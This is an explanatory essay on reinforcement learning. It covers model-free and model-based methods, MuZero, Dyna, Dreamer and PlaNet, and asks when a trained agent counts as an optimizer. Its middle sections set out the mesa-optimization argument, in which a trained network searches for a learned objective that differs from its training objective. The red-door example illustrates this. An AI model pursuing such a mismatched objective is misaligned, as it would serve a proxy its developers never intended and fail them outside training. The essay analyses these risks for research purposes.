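# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning agents as products of optimization and as optimizers

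## Reinforcement learning, models and planning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions instead of being shown the right ones, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

Researchers divide reinforcement learning methods into two types. Model-free methods improve the agent directly from the rewards it has received. Model-based methods also use a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward that an action would bring, so the agent can evaluate an action without taking it.

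Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning both produce agents by optimization, since training searches for an agent that collects more reward. Some of these agents clearly run a second search when they act. MuZero, a game-playing program, uses a learned model to explore possible continuations before each move. Model-free agents are reputed to act by reflex, mapping observations directly to actions, but how accurate this is remains disputed. The dispute depends on a few ideas that a very small example can show.

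### States, rewards and values

At each time step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows which action, a rule for rewards, a distribution over starting states and a discount. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

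For example, an agent might start in a maze where it can go left to one room or right to another. Leaving the left room gives a reward of 4, and leaving the right room gives a reward of 2. The first move gives no reward, and the only action in a room is to leave by its exit, so the agent's only decision is whether to go left or right.

The agent's aim is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount, a number between 0 and 1 that researchers write as $\gamma$, fixes how much less:

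$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount of 0.9, going left gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and going right gives 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With a discount of 0, the agent would be indifferent between the two doors, because neither gives an immediate reward.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. It can be a table, a formula or a large neural network, and it can be random, such as "go left with probability 0.5". A value function estimates the total future reward an agent can expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state. Values depend on the policy the agent follows afterwards. The start of the maze is worth 3.6 to an agent that always goes left, but only 2.7 to one that flips a coin, which is the average of 3.6 for going left and 1.8 for going the other way.

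### Learning values from experience

Suppose the agent knows nothing about the maze and keeps a table with an entry for each action in each state, all of them zero at first. A temporal-difference update corrects one entry after each step, using the entry for the state that came next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward that followed, and $s'$ is the next state. The bracketed term is the error, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one that includes a step of real experience. The step size $\alpha$ sets what fraction of that gap the update closes.

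Say that earlier visits have already taught the agent that the left room is worth 4, and that the step size is 0.5. The agent stands at the start, with "left" still at 0, and goes left. The reward is 0 and the room it enters is worth 4, so the better-informed estimate is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The update closes half the gap, and "left" moves from 0 to 1.8. The next walk moves it to 2.7, the next to 3.15, and the estimates settle towards 3.6. The same process brings "right" to 1.8. (That the first half-finished estimate for "left" equals the final value for "right" is a coincidence of the numbers.)

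The agent had to learn the left room's value before it could learn the start's. On the first walk the room's value is still zero, so stepping into the room doesn't change the start's value. The agent learns only when it takes the exit, and that step updates the room's value. Information about a reward therefore moves backwards, and in a long maze one-step updates may need many walks to carry it to the entrance.

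The agent must also try actions that look bad. If it happens to explore the right side first, "right" acquires a positive value while "left" is still at zero, and an agent that always chooses the action with the higher value will keep going right forever. Training methods add some randomness to prevent this.

### Learning the policy directly

A second kind of model-free training leaves out the table of action values and adjusts the policy itself. Write $\theta$ for the policy's adjustable numbers, which in a neural network are its weights, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. After the agent has taken an action and seen the return $G$, the policy-gradient update is

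$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(G - v(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction in which to change the weights to make the chosen action more probable. The factor in brackets is the difference between the return and $v(s)$, the return the agent expected from that state. It sets the size and sign of the change, so actions that turn out better than expected become more likely and those that turn out worse become less likely. The logarithm corrects for how often the policy chooses each action. Without it, an action the policy already favours could become more probable than a better one simply because it is updated more often.

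If the policy in the maze starts by choosing left and right with equal probability, the expected return is 2.7. Suppose the agent goes left and gets a return of 3.6, which is 0.9 more than expected. If the policy has one adjustable number per action and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its number, an update with a step size of 0.5 raises the probability of going left from 50% to about 61%. Had the agent gone right, its return would have been 0.9 less than expected, and the update would have lowered the probability of going right by the same amount.

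Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, alongside a value function, called the critic, which estimates the expected return. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained their agents this way in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. One network used the whole history of observations to produce both the action probabilities and the value estimate. To train it, they counted real rewards for a limited number of steps and used the value estimate for the rest, rather than waiting for the full return.

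The update uses only the action, the return that followed and the network's own outputs. Such training is model-free in the sense that the update contains no prediction of the next state. This leaves open what the weights compute after many updates.

### Looking ahead with a model

Suppose an agent has a model of the maze instead of a table of values. The model has four entries: going left from the start leads to the left room with reward 0, going right leads to the right room with reward 0, exiting the left room gives reward 4, and exiting the right room gives reward 2. The agent can plan, which means it can choose actions by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible action sequences. "Left, then exit" has a discounted return of 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and "right, then exit" has one of 1.8, so the agent goes left.

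Before taking a step, the planner has the same values that temporal-difference learning reached after many walks. It also has less to redo if someone changes a reward in the maze, since only one entry in its model needs correcting.

Planning depends on an accurate model. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 1 at the left exit, the planner computes 0.9 for left and 1.8 for right, goes right, and gathers no evidence of the mistake. The computation required also grows quickly with the number of steps planned ahead. With four actions per step, there are more than a trillion sequences of twenty steps, so practical planners explore only promising branches and use a learned value function to score the positions where they stop.

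The difference between a planner and a learner is less obvious than the maze suggests. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, defines a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics, whether a programmer supplied the model or the agent learned it. An agent with a model can return to the same state and try a different action as often as it likes, while an agent in the real environment has to continue from wherever its last action took it.

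Their other distinction is whether a method stores a solution for all states. A pure planner works out an answer for its current state and then discards it, while a learner keeps a policy or value function that covers every state. The two distinctions can classify the same method differently. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, looks like a planner because it has the rules and searches with them, but like a learner because it trains a policy and a value function. Moerland and colleagues resolve this by defining reinforcement learning as any method that stores a solution for all states, and calling it model-based if it also uses a model. A system that learns a model and plans over it but stores no general solution is therefore not model-based reinforcement learning under their definition.

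That last ruling is narrower than common usage, which counts any training or acting that uses a model as model-based. The broad sense is better for asking what agents do when they act, because the answer then does not depend on what else the system stores, but it covers very different cases. Dyna, for example, can use its model to improve stored values and then act by looking them up, while AlphaZero searches before every move.

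### Training algorithm, frozen network, run-time computation

Much confusion in this area comes from using one word, such as "agent" or "model-free", for three different things.

Training algorithms, such as temporal-difference and policy-gradient updates, change the agent's weights. They run over large amounts of experience; Guez and colleagues trained their Sokoban agents for up to a billion steps of play. Once training stops, the algorithm need play no part in how the agent behaves.

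Training produces a frozen network, meaning one whose weights no longer change. The weights are a long list of numbers that do nothing by themselves.

At run time, when the trained agent acts, its weights are frozen. They transform each observation into an action through a series of intermediate numbers called activations. A simple feedforward network starts afresh with each observation, while a recurrent network carries some activations from one step to the next, so its internal state can develop over an episode even though its weights stay fixed. The recurrent networks of Guez and colleagues also run their core several times on the same observation before the agent acts, using the same weights each time. Each pass is called a tick, and three ticks per action worked best almost everywhere they tried it.

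A network that has stopped learning can still do a lot of computation between seeing and acting, and what kind of computation it does is a separate question from how it got its weights. Suppose we freeze two agents in the maze, one that stores the numbers 3.6 and 1.8 and one that stores the four-entry model and looks ahead. Both go left every time. An observer who watched only their moves in the unchanged maze could not tell them apart, though the first agent reads the two numbers from memory and the second computes them from predicted consequences.

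In the plainest sense, to optimize is to search among options for one that scores high on some measure. Training searches over weights for high expected return, so every agent here is a product of optimization. The look-ahead agent also optimizes at run time, searching over action sequences for high predicted return. The agent with two stored numbers is a harder case, because it does compare two options, but picking the larger of two entries involves hardly any search. A recurrent network produced by model-free training could be searching like the look-ahead agent or just comparing stored values, and we can't tell which from its training algorithm alone.

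### Sokoban

The maze is too small to help with that question, because any agent can memorize two numbers. Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle video game.

The player sees a warehouse from above, as a grid of walls and floor squares. Some floor squares are targets, and there are as many targets as boxes. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond the box is free. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes. The level is complete when every box is on a target.

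A wrong push can make a level unsolvable because the player cannot pull boxes. To push a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left. A box in a corner has walls on two adjoining sides, so there is no square from which to push it out, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box against a straight wall can only slide along it, because the player cannot get between the box and the wall. Two boxes side by side against a wall block each other, so neither can move again.

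Some pushes that make a level unsolvable even look like progress. For example, a room's only entrance may be a passage one square wide that turns a right angle. One target lies on the square where the passage turns, and inside the room a box still has to go onto another target. Pushing a box from outside onto the target at the turn completes a quarter of a four-box level. But that box is now in a corner and can never move again, so the player can no longer enter the room. The player may make dozens more moves before the mistake shows, and no sequence of moves can repair it. A model's reversible access is very useful here, because a push that is permanent in the warehouse can be undone in a simulation.

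Guez and colleagues used a program to generate many levels, each ten squares by ten with four boxes, and kept some apart for testing. They also built medium and hard sets by filtering the levels according to whether an already trained agent could solve them.

A conventional program could search through every position in a single Sokoban level of this size, because for one layout of walls there are fewer than 400 million ways to place four boxes and a player on a hundred squares. But a table of values for one level is useless on the next, where the walls and targets are elsewhere. Deciding whether an arbitrary Sokoban level has a solution is also PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect no fast general method. An agent that meets a new level in every episode has to rely on patterns that carry over from other levels, work out something about the current level at run time, or do both.

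## The view that explicit search at run time marks an optimizer

An agent facing a new Sokoban level is easiest to classify when its programmers have written a search into it, because anyone can find the search in the code. Before each move, the agent proposes sequences of actions, predicts where they lead and compares the results. One view is that this procedure separates agents that optimize from agents that training has merely optimized. On this view, MuZero is an optimizer when it acts because it runs such a search, while a model-free policy has no search and only carries out what training put into its weights, however well it plays.

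The view has several strengths. Search can handle a position that never came up in training because it works out an answer for that position, whereas a stored response helps only if the position resembles an old one. Classifying agents this way doesn't require guessing what millions of weights are doing. An explicitly programmed search also has a setting for how many continuations it explores, which comes close to a numerical measure of how much the agent optimizes while acting.

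### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives this view its theoretical backing. It defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

On this view, a system is an optimizer only if it runs the search itself. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm. Its designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of most image classifiers, which a training algorithm has optimized for low error but which do not optimize anything themselves.

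Under this definition, an optimizer can search through outputs, plans, policies or strategies. The look-ahead agent in the maze searches a space of two plans, and a training algorithm searches a space of possible weights, so both qualify. The definition sets no minimum size for the space, and the search need not run before every action. In an interview with Filan (2021), the host of a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger counted people as optimizers because they sometimes compare strategies and pick one, even though they act on habit much of the time.

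Finally, the system has to contain the measure it selects by. Filan tested this clause with a maze-solving program with misleading labels. The variable labelled as the utility holds a function that measures path length, and the one labelled as the maximizer holds a function that minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the labelled utility, because what counts is the role a quantity plays in the computation.

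Hubinger and colleagues say that a table that learns the right output for each input separately can never be an optimizer of the kind that worries them, so they would presumably leave out the maze agent that stores only the numbers 3.6 and 1.8. But they also concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", so the agent remains a hard case.

### Structure, not behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues argue that being an optimizer is a property of the algorithm a system runs, and that its inputs and outputs alone cannot settle whether it is one. Hubinger explained why to Filan with the example of an agent trained on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. The agent could learn the objective of reaching the exit or the objective of reaching the arrow, and it would behave identically on every training maze in either case. If the arrow were instead in the middle of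 a larger maze, an agent with the first objective would head for the exit and an agent with the second would head for the arrow. A set of heuristics with no internal objective could also match both agents in training, and might behave differently from either in the larger maze.

Behaviour during training can't distinguish these agents, so predicting what they will do elsewhere requires some knowledge of their internals. Hubinger's example of a system whose appearance may mislead was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. Hubinger guessed that the agents mostly ran on heuristics, with perhaps a little search, even though they looked as if they were trying to win. On this account, training had selected those heuristics because they won games. Hubinger acknowledged that this was a guess, since nobody had looked inside the agents.

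The base optimizer is the training algorithm that produces a network. If the network is itself an optimizer under this definition, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because it optimizes one level below the training algorithm. The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. They compare training to evolution, which selected both plants and people for reproductive success. Plants carry out the heuristics that evolution gave them, while people also search for ways to get what they want, which often isn't more offspring.

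The base objective is what training selects for, usually expected return in reinforcement learning. The mesa-objective is whatever measure the trained network uses in its own search. They have separate names because they can differ. Suppose every door in the training mazes is red and the agent gets a reward for reaching a door. A network that searches for routes to red things gets the same reward in these mazes as one that searches for routes to doors. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first network would head for the chair and miss the reward.

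### The definition does not exclude model-free networks

Hubinger and colleagues allow that a network trained without a model could still search. Their example of a neural network that optimizes is TreeQN, whose designers built a tree search into the network that computes action values. They add that a deep Q-network, which learns action values by temporal-difference updates without a model, could in principle learn a similar algorithm by itself if it were expressive enough. They expect recurrent networks to be more likely to do this, because carrying activations forward gives a network more time to compute and lets it store intermediate results.

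They also explain why training might favour it. They measure optimization in bits, one for each halving of the set of candidates, and point out that the halving can happen during training or at run time. Let training supply $P$ bits in total, and let the environment contain $N$ situations that each require a completely different policy. Suppose the trained network does $x$ bits of searching in each situation, and training has to spend $f(x)$ bits to produce a network capable of that. Training divides what remains among the situations, so each one gets

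$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and each bit of run-time search takes ten bits of training to produce. With 5 situations, a network without search gets 200 bits per situation, while a network whose training all went into search gets 100. With 100 situations, the network without search gets only 10 bits per situation, and the searching network still gets 100.

The formula assumes that situations have nothing in common, but even freshly generated Sokoban levels share a lot. For example, a box in a corner is stuck in every level. Sokoban is therefore not a clear example of the case with many situations. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it is better treated as a reason to look for learned search than as evidence that agents have learned to search.

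In the comments under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of this part of the paper, one reader doubted that training must produce search even for chess, arguing that a very large bundle of heuristics could play well with enough capacity and training. Another commenter replied with an invented game in which two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string. After each turn, the string is replaced by its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code with no visible relation to the original. Player 1 wins if the first binary digit is 1 after ten turns. It is hard to imagine a useful rule of thumb for this game, but a search through its 1,024 possible sequences solves it. The first reader accepted the example, limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, and admitted having no definition of them.

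The stricter, architectural version of the view, on which an agent without a separate model cannot be searching, comes from the way reinforcement learning researchers sort their methods, not from Hubinger and colleagues. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, follows the standard division, in which planning comes after constructing a model. This division is a fair description of how people build agents. It becomes a claim about what trained networks compute only if one also assumes that a model must be a component someone deliberately included.

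### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero is the best case for the view because its search is so easy to point to. Its predecessor AlphaZero had the rules of each game, in the form of a simulator that supplied the next position, the legal moves and the end of the game. MuZero does without the simulator and learns a substitute, which consists of three functions, all neural networks:

- The representation function, or encoder, turns past observations into a hidden state, an array of numbers: $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$. For Atari video games it compresses the last 32 frames, and the actions that led to them, into a grid of six squares by six with many numbers per square.
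- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value: $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$.

The dynamics function is the model. It is an unusual one, because the hidden state only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies. Training does not require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen, or to contain enough information to reconstruct them.

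The search that uses these functions is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 per move in Atari. Each simulation starts at the current hidden state and selects an action at each node until it reaches an action that no simulation has tried there. The dynamics function then predicts the reward and hidden state for that action, the prediction function evaluates the new state, and the tree gains a node. Finally, the simulation adds one to the visit count of every action along its path and uses the result to update each action's average value.

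The choice at each node follows a fixed rule. For every action $a$ the search computes

$$Q(a) + 1.25\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

and takes the action with the highest score. $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. $P(a)$ is the probability that the network gives the action before any search. $N(a)$ is the number of visits, and the sum counts the visits to all actions at that node. (The full rule adds a logarithmic term to the 1.25, which is negligible for the small counts below.) The second half of the formula is a bonus for actions that the network suggests and the search has so far neglected.

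Suppose a node in a board game has two moves. The network gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. After nine visits, seven to the first move and two to the second, the average values are 0.3 and 0.5. The square root of nine is 3, so the scores are

$$0.3 + 1.25 \times 0.8 \times \tfrac{3}{8} = 0.675 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 + 1.25 \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{3}{3} = 0.75$$

The search tries the second move, although the network gave it a quarter of the first move's probability. If that simulation returns a value of 0.1, the second move's average falls to 0.37 and its score to about 0.56, and the search goes back to the first move. If it returns 0.5, the second move scores 0.698 against the first move's 0.695 and gets another visit.

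If the values stayed at 0.3 and 0.5, the visits would be roughly even after 50 simulations, but about 83% would have gone to the second move after 800. The network's initial suggestion has a large effect on a short search, and that effect shrinks as the search gets longer.

MuZero then chooses its real move by visit count. In the simplest setting, the probability of a move is its share of the visits, so if one move has seven visits and another has two, the first has a 78% chance. Lowering a temperature setting favors the most-visited move more strongly. At the lowest temperature used in Atari training, the same counts give that move a chance of more than 99%. After the move, the environment returns a new observation, and MuZero searches again from the new position.

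*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two policies in MuZero. The policy prior is what the network suggests before the search, and the behaviour policy is what the search produces. Calling both of them "MuZero's policy" causes much confusion about whether MuZero plans.

### Training on the results of search

The search also supplies training data. Training takes a stretch of real play, feeds the actual actions through the dynamics function for five steps, and compares the predictions at every step with what happened. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

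$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The reward part compares the predicted reward with the observed reward $u$. It drops out in board games, which have no rewards before the end. The value part compares the predicted value with a target $z$, which is the final result in board games. In Atari, $z$ is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those. The policy part compares the policy prior with $\pi$, the distribution of visits from the search. The final term discourages large weights.

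In the example above, 800 simulations gave the second move about 83% of the visits, while the prior gave it 20%. If MuZero had faced this position, training would push the prior towards 83%, and the next search from a similar position would start from a better suggestion. Results that MuZero computes at run time thus end up in its weights, which is why the trained network alone, with a single simulation, already plays Atari games well, as Schrittwieser and colleagues found.

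### A written search around trained networks

MuZero meets every clause of the definition. It searches internally over action sequences and selects among them by predicted rewards and values that it computes explicitly. Programmers wrote the steps of each simulation, the selection rule with its constant of 1.25, and the rule for turning visit counts into a move, and they set the number of simulations. Training produced the hidden states that the search moves through, the predictions of what follows each action, and the values that determine which sequence looks best. So MuZero is both a product of optimization and an optimizer.

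Whether it is also a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one takes the word. The base optimizer did not discover MuZero's search, and in the comments to Hubinger and colleagues, a reply in the authors' own voice says that systems with hard-coded optimization "aren't mesa-optimizers". The paper is looser. When it discusses hard-coding an optimization algorithm, it still calls the result a mesa-optimizer and asks how to train its objective. The stricter usage seems more useful here, since it reserves the word for search that training came up with. (Whether the Sokoban networks qualify, and whether the definition is the right one in the first place, are harder questions that depend on evidence from inside those networks.)

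A network with a search written around it may or may not also search within a single pass. In the discussion that included the reply about hard-coded optimization, the authors' side also suspected that AlphaZero's policy network does some searching of its own, but nobody offered evidence either way.

### Why safety researchers want a visible line

A researcher worried about an agent pursuing the wrong objective would much prefer its search to be explicit. With MuZero, an engineer can record which lines of play the search explored, how often it visited each and what value it assigned them. The engineer can also cut the number of simulations from 800 to 50, or remove the search and choose moves from the policy prior alone.

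These advantages are real but smaller than they look. The record shows action sequences and scores, but the hidden states in between have no agreed meaning, so it may be impossible to tell what the model predicts will happen on the board. Removing the search also does not remove what training copied from it into the weights.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest hard-coding search as a way to make learned search less likely. If the program around the network already does strong optimization that suits the task, such as Monte Carlo tree search, this "might decrease the benefit" of the network learning to optimize. MuZero's training also creates a pressure in the other direction. It trains the policy prior to reproduce, in one pass, the result of hundreds of simulations, and any internal computation that approximates a search would help with that. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

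Their other reason for hard-coding the search is that it gives programmers more direct control over the objective. A mesa-optimizer that arises in ordinary training gets its objective indirectly, because training evaluates only its behaviour, so a bad objective that happens to produce good behaviour survives. If instead one component predicts reward and a hard-coded search maximizes the prediction, training can correct the prediction whenever it is wrong, even if the resulting action was fine.

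This has a limit, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, because the data still don't fully determine the learned objective outside the conditions of training. In the red door example, a reward predictor trained only on red doors could just as well assign its reward to redness, and a strong search would then find good routes to red chairs. MuZero's model has a related weakness, since He and colleagues found that its predictions get worse for policies unlike the ones that generated its training data.

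Hubinger and colleagues think that a network that is not an optimizer might be safer even with a flawed training objective, because it may not push that objective to an extreme. This hope motivates defining optimizers by search, because an agent without search would have only habits, which might fail in milder ways. But they also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives that worry them.

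In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes finding the search process inside a trained AI, finding the AI's internal representation of what its designers actually want, and directing the search at it. This would remove the problem of a mismatched mesa-objective in one step. It assumes that the AI contains a search that accepts different targets and that its concepts match ours well enough to identify the right target. Choosing a good target would be as hard as before.

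Commenters questioned how far search can be separated from its objective. One gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with many specialized shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the shortcuts would be useless. Likewise, MuZero's search code could stay the same, but the policy prior and values that guide the search come from training to win and would need retraining for a new goal. Wentworth answered that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a helpful guide whichever exit you want to reach.

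All of these proposals are easier when the search is a distinct piece of code. The online essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that learned search in current networks won't look like that. It is more likely to be a messy mixture of heuristics and search-like abilities, spread through the whole network and growing gradually as models become more capable. An engineer could not switch off such a search by deleting a single loop.

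## The view that the timing of planning matters more than having a model

A second view classifies agents by when they plan rather than by whether they have a model. MuZero searches with a learned model before every move, while some other agents use a model only during training and then choose each action with a single pass through a policy network. On this view, only MuZero optimizes at run time, even though researchers call both kinds of agent model-based.

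### Two times to use a model

The distinction is a standard textbook one. In decision-time planning, the agent uses its model to choose the action it is about to take. In background planning, the training process uses the model to improve a policy or value function, and the agent later acts on the stored result. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods in the same way. Their classic decision-time method is model-predictive control, and their classic background method is Dyna. ("Planning" has a broad sense here. Background planning includes any use of a model to improve a policy, even if nothing ever compares whole action sequences.)

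*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes a decision-time planner as one that computes values for the current state, picks an action and usually discards the values, then starts again at the next state. A background planner keeps improving one stored value function, often at states far from the agent's current one, so most of the computation behind an action may be finished long before the agent needs it.

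### Dyna

Richard Sutton described Dyna in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). The simplest version, Dyna-Q, keeps two tables. One holds action values, and the other is a model that records, for every state and action tried so far, which reward and next state followed. Each step of training has four parts:

1. The agent takes a real action and observes the reward and the next state.
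2. A temporal-difference update corrects the value of that action.
3. The model stores the reward and next state.
4. The program picks a previously tried state and action at random, looks up the outcome in the model, and applies the same temporal-difference update to it. It does this $n$ times.

With $n$ set to zero, this is ordinary model-free learning.

In the two-room maze, an agent starts with all values at zero, a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5. On its first walk, it goes left and leaves by the exit. The real updates raise the value of exiting to 2 but leave the value of going left at 0, because the room it entered was still worth nothing at that point. If Dyna-Q then makes four simulated updates and happens to pick going left, exiting, going left and exiting, the value of going left rises to 0.9, exiting to 3, going left to 1.8 and exiting to 3.5. A model-free agent would need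 three real walks in total to reach the same values.

In a textbook experiment on a maze with 47 squares, an agent without simulated updates needed about 25 episodes to come close to the best route, while an agent with 50 simulated updates per real step needed about three.

Apart from some random exploration, a Dyna-Q agent takes the action with the highest stored value in its current state, without using its model. Sutton called execution in Dyna fully reactive, in the sense that "no planning intervenes between perception and action". If the values were frozen, deleting the model would not change how the agent acts.

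Sutton saw this as an advantage. In *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, he argued that such a system responds with minimal delay while planning gradually makes its responses optimal, however deep a search the task would otherwise need. He also pointed out that large tasks don't fit in a table, and that the learning methods needed to replace it were a significant limitation.

### The Dreamer family

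The Dreamer agents follow Dyna's design but use neural networks instead of tables. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3, which consists of a world model (a learned model of the environment), an actor and a critic.

The world model learns from recorded experience to compress each observation into a compact state and to predict the next state and reward that an action would bring. Starting from a recorded state, the actor picks an action and the model predicts the result. This repeats for up to 16 steps, producing a sequence called an imagined rollout. The critic estimates the rewards after the rollout ends, and policy-gradient updates then train the actor on the rollout.

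In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples its actions from the actor "without lookahead planning". Part of the world model still runs, because the actor reads a state that the model's encoder and recurrent network compute from past observations and actions. But DreamerV3 doesn't use the parts that predict future states and rewards to choose the action.

Dreamer can complete long tasks even though it acts without search. DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

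*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which moved all of the training out of the game. The researchers first trained a large transformer on 2,541 hours of recorded human play to predict the next video frame from past frames and the player's actions. They then trained it to predict rewards and the players' actions too, which produced a first policy by imitation. Finally, they trained this policy with reinforcement learning inside the world model, keeping the transformer frozen and updating only the small policy and value networks attached to it.

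In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made the pickaxe in 11%. No earlier agent had found a diamond after learning only from recordings.

### Optimizing a plan at every step

Model-predictive control is almost the reverse of Dyna. The controller uses a model to find a good sequence of actions from the current state, usually over a fixed number of steps called the horizon. It carries out only the first action, observes the result, and computes a new sequence, so a surprise at one step can change the plan at the next.

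*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduces PlaNet, which plans at decision time with a learned model and has no policy or value network. At every step, the planner draws many random action sequences, predicts the rewards along each one and keeps the best sequences. It then fits a new distribution to those, draws from it, and repeats the process several times.

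Suppose the agent is choosing how hard to push a cart, and the model predicts the best result at a force of 1.5. In the first round, the planner might draw forces of −1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.7. The best two are 1.1 and 1.7, so in the second round it draws forces around their average, 1.4. The real planner does this for a whole sequence of actions at once and evaluates thousands of sequences per step. It then returns the average first action of the final distribution and discards everything else.

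PlaNet chooses every action by searching with its model. Removing a Dyna agent's model after training would not change its actions, but PlaNet could not choose an action without its model.

PlaNet adds up predicted rewards only as far as its planning horizon, so it ignores any rewards after that. In the maze, a planner with a horizon of one step would predict zero reward behind both doors and could not choose between them. Stored values would fix this, because the planner could add the value of the room behind each door, which is 4 on the left and 2 on the right.

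This was one of the reasons for building Dreamer. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) reports that the first version of Dreamer averaged 823 points over 20 simulated control tasks after five million steps, while PlaNet averaged 332. The best model-free agent, D4PG, averaged 786 after 100 million steps. The comparison with PlaNet is informative because both agents learn the same type of world model, but it doesn't isolate timing because Dreamer also has a value function that accounts for rewards beyond the horizon.

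### Planning at both times

AlphaZero and MuZero use planning both to act and to learn, since the search that picks their moves also supplies their training targets. Hamrick and colleagues describe MuZero's acting as a form of model-predictive control and its training as approximate policy iteration, which alternates between improving a policy and learning the improved version.

Alver and Precup classify any algorithm that plans at run time as decision-time planning, which puts MuZero in the same group as PlaNet. This grouping suits a view based on timing, but it leaves out that PlaNet cannot choose actions without search, whereas MuZero can still act on its policy prior.

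### Strengths and weaknesses

Background planning lets an agent act quickly. PlaNet has to evaluate thousands of action sequences before each action, while Dreamer's actor makes one forward pass. With a large world model, planning before each action can be too slow to be feasible. Dreamer 4's world model generates video at 21 frames per second on one GPU, and Minecraft runs at 20, so a planner on that hardware could look about one frame ahead before each action.

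Decision-time planning has the advantage when circumstances change. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to a corrected model's ability to improve behaviour immediately, provided the model is accurate. Hamrick and colleagues also credit decision-time methods with robustness to uncertainty, but warn that they may be insufficient when rewards are rare or a game requires long-term strategy. They write that background planning usually needs less real experience than model-free learning, but is brittle in the same way when the deployed agent meets situations unlike those in training.

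Model errors hurt both kinds of planning. A controller that replans at every step can correct its predictions with each new observation, but in background planning the errors end up in the policy. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how errors accumulate over imagined rollouts and how a policy can learn to exploit them. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that the rollouts follow the current policy, so training may steer the agent into the states where the model is least accurate. One recent method, World-VLA-Loop, therefore keeps retraining the model on the updated policy's own rollouts.

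Alver and Precup compared a simple decision-time planner, which simulates each available action followed by a fixed policy and takes the best action, with a version of Dyna that plans until it has found the best policy according to its model. They showed that if the model ranks the two resulting policies in the right order, the Dyna policy does at least as well in the real environment. If the model ranks them in the wrong order, the simple planner does at least as well, because Dyna has optimized more thoroughly for an inaccurate model.

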